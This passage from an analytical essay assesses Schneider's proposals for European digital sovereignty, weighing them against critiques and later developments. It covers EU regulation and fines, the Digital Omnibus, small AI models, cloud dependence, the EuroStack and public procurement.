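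Schneider recognises these differences. The policy paper describes BRICS as a very mixed group and argues that Europe has an opening with countries that criticise the West but would gain little from an order led by China or Russia. It recommends separate coalitions for separate policies. India could then work with the EU on public infrastructure or competition law without agreeing on government access to data. This approach suits the alliances the paper proposes, but it is less convincing for a movement with a common programme, because local control of data can mean control by citizens in Brazil and by a ministry in India.

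Some partners are also more exposed to pressure than others. In 2025 the US put a 50 percent tariff on Brazilian exports and demanded, among other things, that Brazil drop its regulation of social networks. A forum for sharing best practice would not help much against such pressure. Brazil would need partners willing to buy more of its goods or retaliate on its behalf, and Schneider does not discuss either option.

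### Does talk of sovereignty hide dependence?

David Fischer makes a more basic objection in his 2022 article *The digital sovereignty trick*. According to its subtitle, the sovereignty debate "fails to address the structural dependencies of digital capitalism in the global south". A country can pass a strict data law and store all its citizens' records at home, but still depend on other countries for servers, software and engineers. Schneider cites Fischer in an endnote to the policy paper, and again in the German chapter on China's promotion of "cyber sovereignty", but does not discuss his criticism in either.

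Later research supports Fischer. The Oxford School of Global and Area Studies' *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* reports on fieldwork in Kenya, where projects meant to strengthen national control still relied on foreign infrastructure, capital and expertise, and in some cases deepened the country's dependence. In *Reframing Impact*, Grohmann (2026) points out that Meta, Alphabet and Amazon have started "digital sovereignty" programmes, and argues that these programmes turn a political goal into something that a government without its own infrastructure can buy.

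Europe has a similar problem. Reiners and Kachelmann (2025) report in *The EU Digital Strategy between Sovereignty and Green Transformation* that companies outside the EU develop and make 80 percent of the key technologies and services that Europe's digital transformation needs. Europe has 15 percent of the world's capacity in hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that run cloud services, while the US has 54 percent. A European partner may therefore have little to offer a country that wants to stop renting from American cloud providers.

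Fischer's objection is strongest against the ambassador and the policy forums, which would not change who owns the infrastructure. It is weaker against the essay on non-alignment, because the essay's first aim includes local control of infrastructure, and Schneider calls for technology transfer, shared infrastructure and open-source software. Open-source software costs less to license, and a government can adapt it without asking the original supplier. But it still has to run on servers that somebody owns, and Schneider does not estimate what shared infrastructure would cost or say who would pay for it.

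### What the EU has done since

The view that Europe needs partners is now common in Brussels. *Autonomy through partnerships* (2026), from the EU's security research institute EUISS, argues that Europe cannot fix its vulnerabilities without partners elsewhere. The development policy think tank ECDPM found in 2026 that a growing number of policymakers want closer ties with Asia, Africa and Latin America to make Europe more resilient. It also found that member states agree more on the goal of sovereignty than on how to reach it.

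The EU adopted an International Digital Strategy in 2025, a few months after Schneider had called for one. According to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Digital sovereignty* (2026), it combines competitiveness, security and social values, and openly treats digital cooperation as a way to serve Europe's strategic and economic interests. Its centrepiece is a "Tech Business Offer", a package of European technology that the EU is to develop for partner countries through Global Gateway. The EU intends to offer "integrated technology solutions" to countries that want to uphold their digital sovereignty. This is uncomfortably closer to what Grohmann accuses Amazon of selling than to the sharing of power and resources that Schneider asks for.

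The Commission says that Global Gateway has mobilised more than €300 billion since 2021, exceeding its target for 2027. Digital projects account for only about 13 percent of that, and critics complain that European telecoms companies have often invested in cities and neglected rural areas. In March 2026 the European Parliament criticised the lack of transparency in how the EU selects projects.

The Heinrich Böll Foundation proposes a stricter test for public money, under which a project must give both the partner country and Europe real operational control. European engineering work on a data centre run by an American cloud company would fail this test. The foundation also wants local businesses and civil society groups to be eligible for EU funds, and warns against counting European corporations' subsidiaries as local companies.

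## Platforms, cloud and AI in Europe after the Draghi report

Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, shaped the debate over what the EU should do about its own technology industry with his September 2024 report to the European Commission on EU competitiveness. He found Europe behind the US and China in AI, cloud computing and venture capital, with only four of the world's top 50 technology companies. He called for €750 billion to €800 billion of extra investment a year across the economy, better digital skills and more data sharing. He also wanted simpler rules, particularly in data protection and competition policy, so that European companies could grow.

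In the policy paper, Schneider accepts most of the Draghi report's diagnosis, including that the innovation gap is real, and adds that some of the frontrunners in AI appear out of reach. But Schneider doubts that lighter rules would produce European champions. Diluting the EU's rules could reduce trust and stability in the digital economy, and would conflict with the EU's ambition to set the world's standard for digital law. The Center for the Governance of Change, in its brief based on the paper, warns that weaker standards could also leave European markets open to domination by foreign companies. It considers simplification necessary but fears that it will turn into deregulation. The Commission had already withdrawn two proposed laws, one on liability for AI and one on privacy in electronic communications.

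The argument about foreign companies is convincing for the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how a few "gatekeeper" platforms may treat smaller competitors. Most gatekeepers are American, so relaxing the law would mainly benefit American companies. Some European companies agree. Watching America's *Big Tech Wants a Say in EU Law* (2025), a German commentary, describes a letter to Chancellor Friedrich Merz from the heads of companies including Zalando, Personio and Ecosia. They said the EU's rules may be the "last chance" to limit Big Tech's power. These companies have their own interests in the matter. Zalando, a fashion platform, went to court to contest its classification as a very large platform under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets duties on transparency and user safety.

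Schneider offers less evidence that strict rules create trust and that trust creates growth. The GDPR's early record partly supports Draghi. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that a week after the law took effect, websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors. The websites tended to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, but it lasted in advertising. A law that covers both small firms and Google can burden the small firms more. This is a good reason to simplify the GDPR for small firms, but not to loosen the DMA.

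### Fines and American pressure

Schneider judges the EU's model by how well it is enforced, and by that standard the GDPR started badly. Most large platforms have their European headquarters in Ireland, mainly for tax reasons, and the Irish data protection authority only began to impose heavy fines in 2022 and 2023. It fined Meta €1.2 billion, the largest fine Schneider lists, and TikTok €345 million. Luxembourg's authority fined Amazon €746 million.

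These sums are large for a regulator but modest for the companies, and Meta's fine was worth roughly four days of its revenue. In the German chapter, Schneider argues that success will depend on whether the authorities can also force companies to adopt business models that comply with data protection law. Otherwise, a company can pay a fine and continue profiling its users.

In 2025 Ireland fined TikTok another €530 million, this time for transferring European users' data to China. Enforcement has also spread to the newer laws. The Commission issued its first DMA fines that April, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta. Apple's fine was less than 0.2 percent of its annual turnover, whereas the DMA allows up to 10 percent. In September the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion under older competition law for favouring its own advertising services, and in December it fined X €120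 million, the first penalty under the DSA.

Critics want the Commission to act faster. In FIfF-Kommunikation's *Digitale Souveränität* (2026), the June issue of a German journal on computing and society, Tomas Rudl writes about the Commission's hesitation in cases against technology companies and the members of parliament who are losing patience with it. The journal's editors hold the Commission and its president, Ursula von der Leyen, partly responsible for weak enforcement.

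American pressure may be one cause. According to Schneider's German chapter, the Trump administration threatened to treat strict enforcement of the DMA and DSA as "extortion" and to answer high fines with higher tariffs. Schneider adds in the essay on non-alignment that Washington wants other governments to drop digital taxes and the EU to weaken the DMA, DSA and AI Act. Canada has abandoned a digital services tax, and India has delayed one. Rebecca Lenhard, a Green member of the German parliament, complains in the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe must have the courage to set its own digital standards* that European digital laws have become bargaining chips in trade disputes.

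Schneider advises staying firm. That is easier when a platform threatens to leave, because it would lose its European customers. Tariffs are harder to resist because they fall on carmakers and machine builders that have nothing to do with the case, and these companies will lobby their own governments to settle. All the 2025 fines came after President Trump returned to office, so the pressure did not stop enforcement. It may have kept the fines low, although regulators often start cautiously with a new law.

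### The Digital Omnibus

The EU has also begun to loosen some of its own rules. The Digital Omnibus has an AI part and a data part. The AI part took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review (July 2026). It postpones the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

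Someone whom a recruitment program wrongly rejects in early 2027 will therefore be able to rely on the GDPR, but not yet on the AI Act's requirements for testing and human oversight. The delay takes away no right permanently, but it gives companies a reason to expect another delay and weakens the EU's case when it asks other countries to copy a law it has not fully applied. The same amendment also tightens the AI Act by adding a ban on AI "nudification" apps, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

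The data part, which was still a proposal in July 2026, would affect individuals' sovereignty over their data more directly. FIfF-Kommunikation's *Big Tech und drumherum* (2025) quotes the German news site netzpolitik.org on the plans. AI companies could train their systems on personal data without asking for consent, and people could only object. Some pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, would no longer count as personal. Companies and authorities could also refuse more requests to see or delete data.

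Netzpolitik.org argues that the Commission is accommodating Big Tech when it should be helping European companies, but the change would help both. European developers such as Mistral would face less legal risk, but Meta and Google hold far more personal data and have more computing power to train on it. Schneider's side predicted this exposure to foreign companies, though nobody can measure it before the law changes.

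Schneider does not appear to have published a response. In July 2026, the University of Hamburg's list of her work had no entries from that year, and she did not contribute to the June issue of FIfF-Kommunikation on digital sovereignty.

### Schneider's programme for AI

Some of the investment Draghi calls for could end up with American companies. A European start-up that receives a public grant for AI may spend much of it on Nvidia's chips and Amazon's servers. Schneider therefore wants public scrutiny of AI spending, and conditions that direct companies towards social goals such as fairness and equity and keep AI policy in line with climate targets. The policy paper does not specify these conditions. It suggests that in some sectors Europe would do better to fund basic research than to try to catch up with the American and Chinese leaders.

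Public procurement would give the state influence as a customer. A ministry that buys software for thousands of offices can insist on features that a single user could not. Schneider also wants governments to support open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and change. She warns that large companies may capture open-source projects, but does not say how to prevent it.

Schneider's most distinctive proposal is to favour small, sector-specific models, which would use good data obtained with consent and need little energy and water. A group of hospitals could, for instance, train a model on X-ray reports that patients had released through a data trustee. The proposal fits her earlier work on who should control data.

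Schneider supports the idea with the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot briefly cut Nvidia's market value by nearly $600 billion in January 2025. She concludes that developers can build sophisticated AI with fewer resources, and that smaller companies may matter more in future. *Das KI-Momentum ergreifen* (2025), a memo from the German foreign policy institute DGAP, also called DeepSeek a turning point, but found that the big American cloud companies still set the limits of what was technically possible.

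### Can efficiency replace computing power?

The gains in efficiency are real. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" that better algorithms had contributed most to the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated the number. In "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025), Ho and colleagues had estimated the gain in efficiency at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that costs €60 million to train today would cost €10 million in a year and less than €2 million in two.

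More efficient algorithms make it cheaper to reach a level that the leaders have already passed. But companies with the most chips benefit from these algorithms too, and can spend the savings on stronger models. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

China is the best test because it has strong researchers but too few chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. This comparison covers only two sites, so it doesn't measure the overall gap between the countries. Chinese labs are still only some months behind the American leaders, which seems to support Schneider's argument. However, they have also used Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. Moonshot, one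 of these labs, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if new US rules end that access completely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times (November 2026).

Schneider's proposal therefore suits tasks with a fixed standard. A tax office that wants to sort letters by subject needs a model that does so reliably, and such a model gets cheaper every year. The proposal works less well where users need the best model available. A bank trying to find flaws in its software before criminals do, for example, may need a better model than last year's best. Developers also often train small models on the output of large ones, so if Europe built only small models, it could still depend on someone else's large ones.

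Some campaigners would welcome that limitation. In the June issue of FIfF-Kommunikation, Friederike Hildebrandt argues for digital sovereignty without generative AI, partly because its data centres waste resources. Schneider does not call for this, but she has not said which tasks Europe should leave to foreign models.

### Cloud dependence

Small models also need servers, and in the German chapter Schneider uses figures from Misha Glenny and Robert Muggah to show who owns them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide more than 65 percent of the world's cloud services, and US companies control 90 percent of Europe's cloud infrastructure. The US has more than 5,400 data centres, about ten times as many as Germany, although the number of data centres does not measure their computing capacity.

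Schneider describes this dependence but says little about how to end it, and the policy paper has no detailed plan for the cloud. The editors of the German volume, Roßnagel, Friedewald and colleagues, are more specific. They note that people already call a public cloud sovereign if the authority using it can switch provider, shape the service and influence the company that runs it. Open-source software helps but is not enough. The editors attribute this modest standard to the dominance of the big, mostly non-European providers.

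FIfF-Kommunikation documents a public dispute between Germany's federal IT security office (BSI) and the Open Source Business Alliance, an industry association, over whether digital sovereignty is achievable at all. The association also criticises the BSI for cooperating with the big US cloud companies. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, worries about what she calls "cyber dominance", the ability of manufacturers to keep permanent access to their customers' systems and data.

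The danger of being cut off is real. In the same issue, Thilo Weichert describes how US sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague stopped its staff and their families from using payment systems run by PayPal and other private American companies.

AI models can become unavailable in a similar way. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare (October 2026). They returned on 1 July. It is unclear how far the order cut off users in Europe, so this case is weaker evidence than the sanctions. But it shows that a US agency can take an American model off the market, and a European hospital that had built a service on one would have no say in the decision.

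The risk that a foreign government could cut off access is a better argument for Schneider's open-source programme than cost. If a developer publishes a model's files, a hospital can run a copy on its own servers, and no government can switch that copy off from abroad. But the strongest models of this kind are Chinese, so Europeans who use them still rely on foreign labs for the next version.

### Should Europe build its own infrastructure?

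Supporters of the EuroStack want a far larger effort. The Heinrich Böll Foundation describes it as a vision of an EU that is sovereign at every level of digital infrastructure, from raw materials to data. Germany's planned platform for digital administration, the "Germany Stack", is supposed to fit into it. The argument for public action is that a new cloud company needs customers to reach scale but cannot attract them until it has scale. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank (2026), considers a wider choice of IT providers to be in the public interest and compares the task to the one European aviation faced in the early 1970s, when governments backed Airbus.

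Schneider criticised the alternatives that followed the Draghi report for being inward-looking and neglecting alliances. This criticism now applies less to the EuroStack. In *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era*, Bria (2026) combines the EuroStack with "deep cooperation with Global South partners" and wants AI, data and computing power to be global public goods.

The EU's plans are smaller than the vision but growing. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, von der Leyen said Europe planned seven AI "gigafactories" (large computing centres) for about €30 billion and would need at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole. For comparison, Stargate, the American AI infrastructure project that Schneider mentions, announced investments of $500 billion over four years. Private money is also arriving. The *Abschlussbericht* (final report) of the Kommission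 Wettbewerb und Künstliche Intelligenz, a German commission on competition and AI, counts about €12 billion for large data centre projects in 2025 alone.

Building more data centres may not make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Binder and Blüml (2026), in *New Analysis on Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, recommend judging each layer of technology separately, from data and models through software and cloud to chips, energy and raw materials. If Europeans owned a gigafactory but filled it with Nvidia chips, they would control who uses the computers but not the supply of new ones.

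Market liberals doubt that the state should intervene. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, has long warned that technological sovereignty can become a cover for protectionism. Most European companies buy cloud services rather than sell them. If a Portuguese manufacturer has to use a more expensive or weaker European service, it becomes less competitive, and the economy may lose more than the cloud providers gain. Market liberals therefore argue that Europe should first remove the barriers between its national markets.

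That last point has wide support. Digital Watch's *Is Europe’s Tech Sovereignty Feasible?* (2026) summarises a panel with Commissioner Henna Virkkunen and the heads of SAP and Capgemini, where market fragmentation emerged as one of the main obstacles for European start-ups. The German commission likewise writes that the state's protective reflexes cannot replace entrepreneurial courage, although it also wants Europe to catch up in cloud and computing immediately.

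The market-liberal argument is strong on cost but does not account for the risk that a service could be cut off for political reasons. A company choosing a cloud provider compares prices and features, and has little reason to consider the harm a shutdown would do to everyone else. Public money for European alternatives is best understood as insurance, which makes sense for payments, hospitals and government records. Such spending is harder to justify for every layer of technology and every customer, as the full EuroStack vision would require.

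### Does buying European amount to protectionism?

The US accuses the EU of using digital rules to protect European companies. In the German chapter, Schneider reports the EU's reply that the rules concern the abuse of market power, regardless of a company's nationality. The essay on non-alignment recommends using public procurement to develop "local digital technologies" as alternatives to Big Tech. Preferring local suppliers means favoring companies by nationality, so the EU's reply does not apply to this kind of procurement.

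Whether a government's cloud requirements are protectionist depends largely on how it writes the contract. A city that wants a new cloud service could accept only bidders with headquarters in the EU, which would be protectionism. Or it could demand open-source code, the right to move its data elsewhere within a month, and protection from orders by foreign governments, which are terms any company may try to meet. American providers would struggle with the last one because US law can oblige them to hand over data they store abroad, not because of their nationality.

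The second approach is also legally safer. The EU and the US have both signed the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement, which forbids discriminating against foreign bidders in the contracts it covers, with exceptions for security. According to FIfF-Kommunikation, Germany's Centre for Digital Sovereignty (ZenDiS) has drafted criteria that could help, for assessing how far a public institution can choose and shape its IT as a whole.

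Fair terms may not satisfy the US government. Airbus, the success behind the Bundesbank's comparison, led to a 17-year dispute over subsidies at the World Trade Organization. But the distinction matters for Schneider's own plans too, because a rule that favoured EU companies as such would also shut out suppliers from Brazil and India, which she wants as allies.
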